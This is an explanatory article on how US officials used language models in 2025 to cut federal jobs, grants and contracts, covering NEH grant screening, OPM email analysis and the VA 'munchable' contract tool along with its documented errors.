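# Use of AI tools in the 2025 United States federal workforce and contract cuts

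## What were the 2025 federal cuts, and what AI tools were at hand?

In 2025, President Donald Trump's administration cut the civilian staff of the United States government by about a tenth and cancelled thousands of federal contracts and grants. Much of the work fell to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body Trump created on his first day in office, and to the agencies that hosted its staff. Some of the people doing this work used language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce text in response to instructions. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), DOGE used a tool built on a language model to flag contracts for cancellation. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal grant-making agency, a DOGE staff member asked ChatGPT whether grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Press reports describe similar uses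 on federal employees' emails, but the evidence for these is weaker. The models were general-purpose products that nobody had trained for the task.

### DOGE and its staff

Despite its name, DOGE was never a department, which only Congress can create. Trump created it through *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order, number 14158, that he signed on January 20, 2025. The order renamed an existing technology unit, the United States Digital Service, as the United States DOGE Service. It also set up a temporary organization inside the service, with an end date of July 4, 2026. Every agency head had thirty days to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. Agencies also had to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to their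 unclassified records and computer systems. This access mattered for what followed because the agencies held the text that a language model would need to work on.

Who ran DOGE was unclear from the start. Trump's transition team had announced that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, would lead it. In February 2025, however, the White House told a court that Musk was a senior adviser to the president and not part of DOGE, as Fortune (2025) reported. Later that month the White House named Amy Gleason as acting administrator. ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, interviewed six current and former officials and concluded that she did not appear to be running the group. Gleason declared in a court filing, which Fox News (2025) quoted, that neither she nor Musk reported to the other. Musk left in May 2025.

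DOGE's people reached the agencies by several routes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, identified 206 DOGE personnel who held posts in the Executive Office of the President between January 2025 and January 2026. They included employees, volunteers and people on loan from other agencies. Others entered through the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much federal purchasing. According to Judge McMahon's ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, GSA hired Nate Cavanaugh and Justin Fox, the two men who handled the humanities grants. They joined a DOGE "Small Agencies Team" that worked out of GSA, and went from there to one small agency after another.

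DOGE's end was as unclear as its leadership. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, said in November 2025 that DOGE was no longer a "centralized entity". In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he added that its principles remained "alive and well". The temporary organization reached its end date on July 4, 2026. The White House budget director, Russ Vought, said there would be no closing report, according to Fox Business' *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026). Two months later, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money* that former DOGE members still held senior government technology posts.

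### The orders behind the cuts

Trump signed two other orders on January 20 that told agencies what to cut. Executive Order 14151, *Ending Radical and Wasteful Government DEI Programs and Preferencing* (Federal Register, 2025), gave agencies sixty days to end DEI and "environmental justice" offices and positions, along with all "equity-related" grants or contracts, to the extent the law allowed. The order does not define "equity-related", as GAO later pointed out in an audit of the Department of Homeland Security. Executive Order 14168, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism* (Federal Register, 2025), barred the use of federal funds to promote "gender ideology". Its long definition of that term centers on the claim that a person's gender identity can replace biological sex as a category.

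On February 26, Executive Order 14222, published in the Federal Register as *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025), gave each agency head thirty days to review all "covered" contracts and grants with the head of the agency's DOGE team, and to terminate or modify them "where appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The order exempted direct assistance to individuals and spending on the military, law enforcement, immigration enforcement, public safety and intelligence. Agency heads could add exemptions in writing.

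Thirty days left little time for the reviews. Homeland Security alone reviewed more than 17,000 contracts that March, or over 560 a day if the work took the full thirty days. According to GAO, each part of the department sorted its contracts into "mission critical", "mission essential" and "other", then recommended what to do with them. An agency with fewer staff to spare, or a DOGE team that did not want to rely on agency staff, had an obvious reason to look for a faster method. None of the four orders mentions artificial intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the February order said only that "modern technology" would transform spending on contracts and grants.

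### How large the cuts were

GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) provides the most careful count of staff losses, covering 22 large agencies. Their combined workforce fell from about 2.27 million at the end of 2024 to 2.01 million in early January 2026, a net loss of nearly 256,000 people, or 11.3 percent. Pew Research Center, using different government data, put the 2025 loss at nearly 238,000, or 10.3 percent. Losses varied widely by agency, from over 45 percent of staff at the Department of Education to about 7 percent at the VA and about 1 percent at Homeland Security.

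Of the roughly 378,000 federal employees who left, 83 percent resigned or retired. About 129,000 of them had accepted a deferred resignation offer, which put them on paid leave until they gave up their jobs later in the year. Agencies dismissed 6,697 people during a probationary or trial period and laid off 6,331 through a reduction in force, the formal legal procedure for layoffs. Each group made up less than 2 percent of the total. Another 39,848 left through other terminations, a category that includes both dismissals for poor performance or conduct and temporary appointments that expired. Many who resigned may have felt pushed, but most departures did not require an official to select individuals, so a tool for judging individual employees could have had a direct part in only a minority of them.

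Contracts and grants are harder to count. By July 2026, DOGE's public list, the Wall of Receipts, showed 13,476 contracts and 15,887 grants as terminated. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) compared the list with the federal procurement database and found no termination action for 2,503 of the contracts. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since officials told GAO that several thousand cancellations at the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) never reached the database. The report also examines problems with DOGE's savings claims. The timing is clearer. DOGE dated 65 percent of the listed contract terminations, and 92 percent of the grant terminations, to April 2025 or earlier. The NEH cuts covered more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, a large loss for the humanities but a small fraction of the total.

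### What the law protects

The law treats employees, contracts and grants differently, and a wrong decision about each has different consequences. An agency can generally dismiss a career federal employee who has completed probation only with notice, a stated reason and a right of appeal. In a reduction in force, agencies must rank staff by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings. Probationary employees have far fewer rights, which made them an early target, but a federal court in California held in September 2025 that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to fire them.

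The government buys goods and services through contracts, and it may end one "for convenience" whenever its needs or priorities change, even if the contractor is not at fault. It then owes the contractor a settlement, which can include costs already incurred and a reasonable profit on the work done. An agency that cancels something it needs will therefore pay for both the settlement and a replacement.

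Grants fund purposes that Congress has chosen, and an agency can end one only as the underlying statute and the grant agreement allow. Grounds can include a breach of the terms, mutual consent or, under some agreements, a finding that the award no longer serves the agency's priorities. Many grants pay for research, writing and teaching, so cancelling one because of the views expressed in that work can also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

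### How a language model sorts documents

By early 2025 anyone with an account could use a commercial language model, either through a chat page or through a program that sent requests automatically. Sorting documents takes little skill either way. For example, an official with a spreadsheet of a thousand grant descriptions could write a prompt, the instruction to the model, such as "Is this grant about farming? Answer yes or no, then give a reason in one sentence." The official or the program sends the prompt with the first description, puts the model's label and reason in a new column, and moves to the next row. A thousand rows can take minutes.

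The model does this by breaking the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculating a probability for each token that might come next. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. If the prompt asks for the label first, the model generates the reason after the label and partly from it, unless it has first written out intermediate steps. The reason may be a good one, but it is not a record of how the model arrived at the label, and it will usually sound plausible whether the label is right or wrong.

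Every model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. GPT-4o, the main ChatGPT model of early 2025, could take about 128,000 tokens through its programming interface, roughly the length of a book. In practice, users often set a tighter limit, because sending whole documents costs more and takes longer than sending the first few pages or a summary. The model cannot take the omitted text into account. At the NEH, the input was a short description from a spreadsheet, without the grant applications.

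These models were also static. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them. A human reviewer who learns that a certain phrase is harmless will remember it when reading the next contract. A static model's output reflects a correction only while the correction remains in the input, for instance later in the same chat or in a revised prompt. If a program sends each document as a fresh request with the same prompt, the model can make the same mistake a thousand times, even if someone corrects earlier results in the spreadsheet. Fixing the mistake requires someone to notice the pattern, then either rewrite the prompt and run everything again or retrain the model.

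A keyword search is much cruder. It uses no language model and flags any text that contains a word on a list. Fox had searched the grant descriptions this way before using ChatGPT, and McMahon reproduces his list, which included "Tribal", "Immigrants", "Equality", "Citizenship" and "Melting Pot". A keyword search misses any text that discusses the subject in other words, and it also flags irrelevant texts. For example, "equity" would flag a study of home-equity loans. Its one merit is that anyone can see exactly why a text was flagged and dispute the choice of word.

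Ordinary rule-based software works on fixed conditions, such as "flag every contract that expires within ninety days and has no money left on it". It returns the same result each time it is given the same data, and a programmer can trace each result to a rule. Perhaps the most important difference for the events of 2025 is that it cannot run until somebody has decided on the rule. A programmer asked to find "equity-related" contracts would have had to ask what the term meant. A language model returns an answer anyway, based on associations from its training, so the lack of a definition can go unnoticed. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and the government admitted in court that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

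### What kinds of evidence exist

The evidence on how officials used these tools varies widely in quality. Sworn testimony and court exhibits are the strongest, because lying under oath is a crime and opposing lawyers can test a witness's account against the documents. In the NEH case, Fox, Cavanaugh and two successive acting heads of the agency answered questions under oath, and the exhibits include the spreadsheet with ChatGPT's answers. Such testimony is still limited to what the lawyers thought to ask.

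Published code ranks next as evidence and is the main support for the VA case. Anyone can read the prompts and see what text the program sent to the model. The code doesn't show what officials did with the resulting list, so that part of the VA case relies on weaker evidence. Leaked documents rank below code because even an authentic draft or proposal can be mistaken for a decision when read out of context. Anonymous sources rank lower still because readers cannot check what they say, though a reporter may have good reason to trust them.

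Unsworn official statements deserve the least weight when no other evidence supports them, because the administration changed its account of Musk's role and DOGE listed 2,503 contracts as terminated without a matching record. DOGE also did not respond to GAO's interview requests or written questions. Reports that AI screened federal employees rely mostly on anonymous sources and on official statements that partly contradict them, so claims about that screening need more hedging than claims about the contracts or grants.

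## Were federal employees' emails and jobs judged by AI?

News reports in 2025 linked AI to officials' efforts to count federal employees' resignations, collect weekly lists of their accomplishments and rank them for layoffs. Reports also linked it to possible monitoring of what employees wrote at at least one agency. The evidence that a language model was used is strongest for the resignations, where the least depended on its judgment.

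### Sorting replies to the resignation offer

On January 28, 2025, OPM emailed all federal employees under the subject line "Fork in the Road", which Musk had earlier used for an ultimatum to Twitter's staff. The email offered deferred resignation, which employees could accept by replying "resign". About 75,000 accepted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawsuit Over OPM's Use of Mass Email System Dismissed* (2025). GAO's figure of 129,000 deferred resignations is higher, presumably because agencies repeated the offer later in the year.

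WIRED, citing internal documents, reported that DOGE staff at OPM had used Llama 2 to process the replies. Llama 2 is a language model that Meta released in 2023 for anyone to download. According to Mezha's summary of the WIRED article, *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters*, the staff ran the model locally and sent no data over the internet. According to ITC.ua's summary, the model's task was to sort the replies.

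The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025) supports part of this account. It traced both the sending of the emails and the analysis of the replies to programming scripts on one specialist's workstation. Those scripts could have run a language model locally or just searched for the word "resign", and the auditors named no language model. They also found that OPM launched the system four days after its new leaders arrived, and that the chief information officer and the acting director approved it without the usual review boards. As a result, nobody recorded or tested the changes beforehand, and there is no ordinary approval file showing how OPM meant to handle the replies.

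A language model is a reasonable tool for sorting these replies. Tens of thousands of people answering a mass email will probably use their own words and include questions, conditions or complaints, and a keyword search would count "I will never resign" as an acceptance. A model's mistake could still do harm if OPM treated a refusal as a resignation, though no documented case has emerged of an employee who lost a job because Llama 2 misclassified a reply. Anyone can check the model's label against the email, because the employee has already made the decision and stated it there. A model used to judge whether that employee's job is necessary would have to supply an answer that the email does not contain.

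### The plan to assess the weekly emails

Musk announced the next mass email on X on Saturday, February 22, writing that employees would soon have to explain what they had done in the past week and that "failure to respond will be taken as a resignation". OPM sent the email within hours, without the resignation threat. It asked employees to reply with about five bullet points by Monday night and copy their managers, and told them to leave out classified information, links and attachments.

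By Monday, three sources had told NBC News that the replies would be fed into a language model to determine whether each person's work was mission-critical, according to NBC Bay Area's version of the story, *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*. The sources said this was why the email had ruled out links and attachments. OPM did not immediately answer when reporters asked whether people would review the responses, and the White House declined to comment.

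The three sources' agreement gives their account some weight, but they were describing something that had not happened yet. The detail about attachments proves little, since any security office would want the same rule for a mailbox open to two million people. NBC Bay Area also quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said that day that Musk had "created these algorithms that are constantly crawling through the data". Johnson was talking about agency data in general and did not mention the emails.

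On Monday night, Musk called the request "utterly trivial" and wrote that an employee passed the test by typing some words and pressing send. If he meant it, only employees who didn't reply would fail, and there was no need for an AI model to judge the replies. But several agencies were openly defying the request by then, which gave him good reason to play it down, so his post does not establish what his staff intended.

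In formal guidance on February 24, OPM's acting director, Charles Ezell, told agency heads that replies should go to each agency's leadership, with a copy to OPM (Ezell, 2025, *Guidance on Government-wide email What did you do last week?*). He asked agencies to review the responses, consider whether people who had not answered were on leave or without email, and decide for themselves what action to take. The memo does not mention AI, but it doesn't rule out a central analysis either, because OPM would still hold a copy of every reply.

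### What became of the replies

The replies would have made a poor data set for any reader, because agencies gave their staff conflicting instructions and many people did not respond. The Justice Department told its staff they did not need to answer. The State Department, the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health told theirs not to, and the director of the FBI asked for a pause. The Agriculture Department called answers voluntary, while the Transportation Department wanted them. Health and Human Services first told employees to reply, then passed on OPM's softer guidance with a warning that "malign foreign actors" might read what they wrote. Two days after the deadline, Trump said that roughly a million people had not responded and were "on the bubble", as OPB reported in *DOGE expects to send another round of emails to federal workers* (2025). If his number was right,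 more than 40 percent of the workforce had sent nothing for an AI model to analyze, many of them because their own agency had told them not to reply.

In its privacy assessment of February 5, a public document on what data the email system collects and why, OPM called replies "explicitly voluntary". On February 28, a group of federal employees already suing OPM over the system asked the court for sanctions, arguing that officials had in fact made replies compulsory. The same day, OPM replaced the assessment with one that omits the word "voluntary", according to FedScoop's *OPM quietly swapped out privacy assessment for governmentwide email system*. In the new version, the consequences of not answering "will vary depending on the particular email at issue".

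The replacement also contains the strongest official evidence that software analyzed the content of the replies. In its *Privacy Impact Assessment for Government-Wide Email System (GWES)* (2025), OPM answered a standard question about whether it used technology to find patterns or anomalies in the data. It wrote that its employees "programmatically evaluate responses" to check the quality of the system and "analyze the substance" of what people sent. OPM expected to refine these analyses over time, and it added that responses "may be used to assist in making personnel decisions". "Programmatically" means with a computer program, which could be a language model or a much simpler script. The wording covers possible uses as well as actual ones. The government's lawyers weakened the document as evidence when they told the court, in response to the motion for sanctions, that they had "never vouched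 for the substantive 'accuracy'" of OPM's privacy assessment.

A second email went out on February 28, and the request then became weekly. Agencies dropped it one by one. The Defense Department ended its version in May with a last message requiring civilian employees to propose one way to cut waste, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon orders civilian employees to submit money-saving ideas* (2025). By mid-June only a few agencies still collected the reports, Axios found in *The Elon Musk DOGE legacy that just won't die* (2025).

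Kupor, who took over at OPM in July, called the process "very manual" and "not efficient" in remarks quoted by The Daily Beast. That description fits managers reading emails better than a language model sorting them, though Kupor arrived five months after the first round and may not have known what DOGE's staff had tried in February. On August 8, Kupor announced in *Supporting Agencies Through Change* (2025) that OPM had ended the process and would no longer keep a central inbox.

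On the same day, OPM's chief information officer, Greg Hogan, wrote a memo to close the system. The OPM Office of the Inspector General reproduced it in its audit. Hogan wrote that the weekly emails had served to set an expectation of accountability, make employees ask whether their work was valuable and help create a "performance based culture". He did not mention finding unnecessary jobs, with or without AI. Hogan had approved the system and was writing after the fact, so he probably described its purposes favorably. Still, if OPM had used the replies to find savings, the memo would have been the natural place to take credit for that.

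The record shows that OPM collected the replies, that scripts analyzed them in some way, and that several OPM officials had access to them through a shared online folder. It does not show that anyone ran the analysis that NBC's sources described. The audit does not mention such an analysis, but that is weaker evidence against one than it seems, because the OPM Office of the Inspector General was examining security and its staff met obstruction. During one demonstration of the system, an OPM official repeatedly cut in and kept the specialist from answering the auditors' questions. Another official interrupted the second demonstration. OPM answered none of the auditors' eight written requests on time and answered six incompletely. The auditors published these findings as an interim report.

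Bloomberg Law reported that in December 2025 Judge Randolph Moss dismissed claims over the system in the employees' lawsuit because the plaintiffs had not shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court could remedy. He therefore did not need to decide what OPM had done with the replies.

### Why five bullet points cannot show whether a job is necessary

Even if DOGE had run the analysis exactly as planned, the results would have been nearly worthless. The problem was the input, so a better model would not have made them useful.

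Whether a job is necessary depends on what would happen if nobody did it. Judging that requires knowing which laws require the work, who else could do it, how long the backlog is and what harm a mistake would cause. An employee's account of last week contains almost none of this. A medical device reviewer might write that she read two applications, attended three meetings and answered a manufacturer's questions, but somebody whose post has been redundant for years could list the same things. In February 2025 the administration laid off dozens of people in the Food and Drug Administration's medical devices division, then began calling some of them back. It had similar trouble with nuclear safety staff. No report blames a language model for those layoffs, but they show how easily even people with access to the agencies' own records can misjudge which jobs matter.

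A single week is also a small sample. Some employees handle rare events, such as dam failures or disease outbreaks, and in a quiet week they will report training and paperwork. Others do seasonal work. Employees with the most sensitive duties could write the least about them, because OPM banned classified information in replies to the first email and extended the ban to "sensitive" information in the next one without defining the term. A model used to identify mission-critical work would therefore have received the least informative replies from people in some of the most critical jobs.

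Employees described their own work under a public threat of dismissal, to a reader they could not see. Managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent their staff sample answers to copy. Someone who writes well, or who asks a chatbot for help, can make routine work sound vital, while a modest or careless writer can undersell important work. In 2026 the nonprofit Citizens for Constitutional Integrity released a first batch of the replies. According to an account carried by SarkariForms, some workers vented their frustration with the task and others recorded their days in minute detail. A model could sort such replies by tone or topic quite well, but it could not tell which employees the government could do without.

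The idea has some merit in a weaker form. No official can read a million emails, but a model could summarize them, group them by subject and identify offices that seem to be doing the same work. A human analyst could then use the results to decide which offices to question, and examine their legal duties, budgets and staffing. NBC's sources instead described a system that would judge each employee's job, and nothing in the plan as they described it would have revealed when a judgment was wrong. Each employee's manager, who received a copy of the reply, was much better placed to judge it.

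### The layoff software

While the emails were going out, WIRED reported that DOGE engineers were modifying AutoRIF, a program agencies had used for decades to help determine whom to lay off in a reduction in force. The next day, the administration ordered every agency to plan for layoffs, and the timing alarmed people. In *Seems a bit DOGE-y*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Kunkler (2025) wrote that federal workers now had to worry about being fired by an algorithm, but acknowledged that no outsiders knew how the engineers had changed the program.

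A new version of AutoRIF was ready by May. Four people told Reuters that developers at OPM, under DOGE's direction, had turned the software into a web program that produced layoff lists much faster than the existing manual process. OPM renamed it the Workforce Reshaping Tool.

OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment for Workforce Reshaping Tool (WRT)* (2025) states that the tool "does not use any artificial intelligence". The program applies fixed rules that match the federal regulation on layoffs. An official uploads a file with each employee's position and the personal details that the regulation counts. The program then sorts the employees in each group of similar jobs into a retention register, a ranked list of who stays longest. All of this happens in the official's web browser, so an outside agency's data never reaches OPM's servers.

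The rules in force in 2025 ranked employees by type of appointment, then veteran status, then length of service, with extra years of credit for good ratings. A veteran with five years of service therefore ranked above a non-veteran with twenty if both had career appointments and did the same kind of job. An employee can look up these rules and recalculate the ranking by hand. OPM's description of the program is an unsworn statement by an interested party, but a false description would be easy to expose, because a program that departed from the regulation would produce registers that did not match it.

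Rules of this kind can still give wrong results when the data are wrong. OPM acknowledged that risk and required users of the tool to confirm that their agency had reasonably verified the records. AI could in principle introduce such errors. Korte reported in *US government employs AI to analyze worker personnel files* that OPM announced in 2025 that it would use AI to clean up its personnel records. A wrongly "corrected" start date could move a person down the list, though no evidence has appeared that this happened.

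The rules also leave the biggest decisions to officials, who must choose which offices to shrink and which jobs to abolish before anyone uses the tool. The program then works out only which employees lose their positions as a result. It made layoffs quicker to prepare, but it assessed employees' work only by counting the ratings that managers had already given.

### Reported monitoring of staff

The most disturbing allegation, that DOGE used AI to search agency communications for hostility to Trump and his agenda, has the least support. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* reported that officials had told some government employees this was happening in at least one agency, the EPA. Reuters spoke to nearly twenty people about DOGE's operations and read hundreds of pages of court documents, but this claim came from two of those people.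 They said Trump appointees had told EPA managers that Musk's team was "rolling out" AI to monitor workers, including for language hostile to Trump or Musk. According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly using AI to monitor government comms*, one manager then warned staff to be careful about what they said, typed and did, and the monitoring reportedly covered programs such as Microsoft Teams.

The two sources reported what appointees had told managers, so they could be truthful even if the monitoring never took place. Nobody has published a prompt, a contract, a flagged message or the name of a model. The appointees may have been describing a working system, a plan or a rumor, or they may have wanted employees to watch their words. Such a warning can silence employees even if no AI ever reads their messages.

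The EPA's denial was narrower than the allegation. The agency told Reuters that it was looking at AI to improve "agency functions and administrative efficiencies" but was not using it in the personnel decisions it made with DOGE. Engadget noted that the EPA did not explicitly address whether AI was monitoring employees for disloyalty. The EPA had by then placed nearly 600 workers on leave, but no published evidence connects any of them with a flagged message.

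### Whether a model's output cost anyone a job

Nobody has publicly traced a federal employee's dismissal to a language model's output. One likely reason is that officials seldom needed a model to evaluate individuals, since most departures were resignations or retirements and formal layoffs followed the retention rules.

A model could still have influenced which offices officials chose to cut, and the employees in those offices would have had no way to find out. The scripts on the specialist's workstation and any labels they produced could settle the matter. In his August 2025 memo, Hogan wrote that he would authorize officials to dispose of all copies of the records in the email system. Some of the replies survive elsewhere, including those the nonprofit released, but no one can tell from a copy of an employee's five bullet points whether a model processed them.

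## How did the Veterans Affairs contract tool work?

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer whom DOGE sent to the VA, wrote the program that DOGE used on the department's contracts. It used a language model to pick out contracts for cancellation and labeled them "munchable", his word for cancelable. He put the code online later that month. ProPublica separately obtained the code from a source, along with a list of contracts the program had flagged.

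### DOGE's first list

In early 2025 the VA had roughly 90,000 contracts worth more than $67 billion, which paid for everything from nursing homes to boiler maintenance. DOGE guessed that a tenth of the money was waste and wanted it cut. According to *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE*, by Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine, DOGE staff picked out more than 870 contracts that looked unnecessary, focusing on those categorized as "consulting" or "research". Nothing in the article suggests that anyone used a language model for this. On February 25 the VA secretary, Doug Collins, announced that the department would cancel nearly $2 billion in contracts. Within two hours the acting head of its health system emailed senior officials, asking them to reconsider more than 100 cuts that could damage clinical trials, cancer care and suicide prevention. The next morning the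 VA halted all the terminations.

In early March the department produced a shorter list. According to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), staff had reviewed nearly 2,000 professional services contracts. They kept those that directly supported veterans or covered work the VA could not do itself, and typically cancelled those for work it could. Both criteria appeared in Lavingia's prompts two weeks later.

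Lavingia started on March 17, eleven days before the thirty-day deadline set by Trump's February order. He had worked as a programmer for nearly fifteen years and had founded Gumroad, a small e-commerce company, but he had no formal training in AI and had never worked in government or health care. He told ProPublica that he finished a first version of the tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code, and spent the rest of the week downloading contracts to his laptop and analyzing them. He said nobody could have done the job by hand in the time allowed. Reading 90,000 contracts in eleven days would have meant reading more than 8,000 a day.

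### Two passes over the first 10,000 characters

The program processed contracts one at a time and kept only the first 10,000 characters of each document. A comment in the code, reproduced in ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, says this was to stay "within token limits". Ten thousand characters of English is about 2,500 tokens, roughly a fiftieth of what OpenAI's GPT-4o could take. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model because the VA already had a contract for it. That explains why he could not send a long contract all at once, but he could have sent it in several pieces. The opening pages of a federal contract tend to contain names, reference numbers and a bare summary, while the description of the work often comes later.

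Before each request, the program sent a system prompt, a standing instruction meant to shape all of the model's answers. The prompt described the model as an assistant that analyzes government contracts and included several rules about which contracts were "munchable".

In the first pass, the program prompted the model to extract ten items from the text, including the contract number, the vendor, a one- or two-sentence description, the total value and the amount still unspent. The model was supposed to write "Not found" for any item it could not find. The rules on what was munchable were irrelevant to this task, and experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can make a model's answers worse.

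In the second pass, the program sent the model the same 10,000 characters, this time with a long list of criteria for deciding whether the contract was munchable. The model returned a label and a written justification. Lavingia then sorted the results for VA staff: "I basically put munchable at the top and then the others below."

The prompts ProPublica published show that the program built the second request from the contract's text and carried over no values from the first. If the program ran that way, a wrong dollar figure from the first request did not affect the label, but it would have misled readers of the list about how much money was at stake.

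### What the prompts counted as munchable

The main criterion was how far a contract's work was from patient care. Level 0 was direct patient care, with a bedside nurse as the example, and Level 1 was "necessary consultants" whose work the VA could not bring in-house. Contracts at both levels were safe. Contracts at Level 2 and above, defined only as "multiple layers removed from veterans care", were munchable. Services that VA employees could "easily" take over and anything related to DEI were also munchable.

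Nearly every justification the model produced contained a form of the phrase "direct patient care". The prompt gave examples of such care, including physical examinations, giving medication, supplying wheelchairs and maintaining "critical" medical equipment. It did not explain how to count layers of distance from the patient, or which equipment was critical. A hospital also needs clean air ducts, working computers and someone to order the drugs, but each of those could be several layers away from the patient on the prompt's scale. The prompt also instructed the model to distinguish clinical from "psychosocial" support without indicating which to keep, even though the department treats large numbers of people for trauma and depression.

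Judging whether VA employees could take over a service in-house requires knowing how many of them there are, what they can do and how busy they are, and no contract contains this information. The prompt instead listed work that was supposedly easy to bring in-house, such as call centers, training, event planning and basic IT support. The model flagged more than 500 contracts on this ground. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how governments use AI, told ProPublica that such services are often cheaper to buy, and that doing them in-house could draw staff away from patients. The VA also had a hiring freeze and was planning to shed about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 employees. Lavingia conceded the point, saying that DOGE didn't want to cut contracts if that would force the VA to hire people.

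The prompt listed 23 kinds of "soft services", Lavingia's term for consulting and administrative work, as munchable. Some entries could cover almost anything, such as "Consulting & Research Services" and "Non-Performing/Non-Essential Contracts". The second is circular, because the model was supposed to work out which contracts were non-essential. Other entries were so narrow that somebody may have copied them from particular contracts. For example, "Case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services" is the everyday work of a cancer registry, which records each patient's tumor and treatment so that researchers can study what works. Another entry covered support for the PACT Act, a 2022 law that expanded care for veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic substances.

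Some of the rules contradicted each other. The list of soft services began with healthcare technology management, which in hospitals usually means looking after medical equipment, but elsewhere the prompt protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment. The prompt also made staffing munchable under one common type of contract, in which an agency places orders as needs arise, but protected bedside nurses. A contract for temporary nurses could fall under both rules. The model had no order of priority for conflicting rules, so which one it applied could depend on the contract's wording.

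The prompt listed 17 exceptions, including financial audits, safety checks on medical devices, hospital accreditation and nursing-home inspections. The model still flagged many audit and compliance contracts as soft services. In one justification, it described a contract as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" but labeled it munchable as administrative support.

The model flagged very few contracts for DEI, which had nearly the least effect of any criterion despite having the most political weight behind it. The prompt did not define the term, and procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract were unlikely to mention DEI. The VA may also have had few DEI-related contracts.

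The prompt also contains some trace of how DOGE staff tested the tool. A section of "clarifications based on past analysis errors" has three items, numbered 2 to 4. They classed as munchable the "lifecycle management" of drugs, backup administrative roles, and extensions of renovation contracts unless directly tied to patient care. All three corrected the model for flagging too little, and none dealt with a contract it had wrongly flagged, so whoever wrote them had apparently checked for contracts that the tool had missed. Lavingia thought the section had probably followed a run in which a colleague complained that the tool was "not being aggressive enough", and he guessed that item 1 was missing because he had disagreed with it.

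### An internet connection and a ceiling lift

Several of the flagged contracts supplied internet service to VA offices. The model correctly identified one of these contracts as providing "data services for internet connectivity". It then applied the two most heavily weighted criteria, and its output described connectivity as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and as something VA staff could "likely" provide themselves.

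The first of these judgments is a fair reading of a bad rule, since an internet connection is not itself patient care. The system prompt did protect electronic medical records and IT "directly supporting patient care", but an office's connection could easily fall outside that wording even if doctors used it to open those records. The second judgment is wrong. VA technicians can run the network inside a building, but the department would still have to buy an internet connection from a provider.

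With the ceiling-lift contract, the problem arose earlier, in the first pass. A ceiling lift is a motorized hoist on an overhead track that lets staff move a patient who cannot stand. The contract paid for preventive maintenance of these lifts at VA medical centers, including three in Maryland, and described them as "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The model returned "Not found" for every field. Perhaps the opening 10,000 characters held only standard clauses, or the program had failed to extract readable text from the file.

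The program had no step for sending a contract with such a result to a person. It ran the second pass on the same 10,000 characters, and the criteria ProPublica published included no instruction for contracts the model had no information about. The model labeled this contract munchable. It wrote that the contract met the criteria, citing a lack of "evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and assuming the services were administrative.

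That reasoning requires evidence that a contract is needed, when it could just as well have required evidence that it isn't. A cautious official would have set a blank file aside, because it gives no more reason to cancel a contract than to keep it. Even a complete copy might not have saved this contract. The model might have treated the lifts as critical medical equipment and spared the contract, or treated their upkeep as healthcare technology management and flagged it anyway.

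These cases show how the tool could fail, but not how often it did. To estimate its error rate, someone who knew the VA well would have to judge a random sample of contracts, including ones the model had not flagged, and compare those judgments with the model's labels. ProPublica showed the code and the flagged contracts to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all considered the script flawed. Their assessments are good evidence that the design was poor, but they do not measure the error rate.

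### Eleven hundred contracts at $34 million

The tool's clearest numerical error was in the value of the contracts. The model gave the same value, $34 million, for about 1,100 of them. Together they would have been worth $37.4 billion, more than half of what the VA said all its contracts were worth, although they were little more than one percent of the total number. Some were worth about $35,000, so the model had overstated their value by a factor of nearly a thousand.

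ProPublica found two causes of incorrect values. Sometimes the program sent the model an outdated version of a contract with a misleadingly large amount, and sometimes the model picked an irrelevant number from the contract. Contracts often contain several figures, such as the price of the first year, the price if the agency takes up every option to extend, and a ceiling on all possible orders, so the request for "total contract value" was ambiguous. Neither cause fully explains why one number appeared more than a thousand times. ProPublica said the model had hallucinated the amounts, meaning it generated false information and presented it as fact.

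The error was avoidable, since the government publishes the value of its contracts on the website USAspending, where a program can look them up by number. Waldo Jaquith, an Obama appointee who oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury Department, told ProPublica that DOGE was looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct". The error was also easy to spot, because anyone who sorted the spreadsheet by value would have seen a thousand identical figures in a row.

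Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said that VA staff later corrected them. No public savings claim is known to rely on the $34 million figure. But anyone reading the uncorrected list would have thought that a $35,000 contract offered about a thousand times its actual savings, and might have given it too much attention.

### How Lavingia and the VA defended the tool

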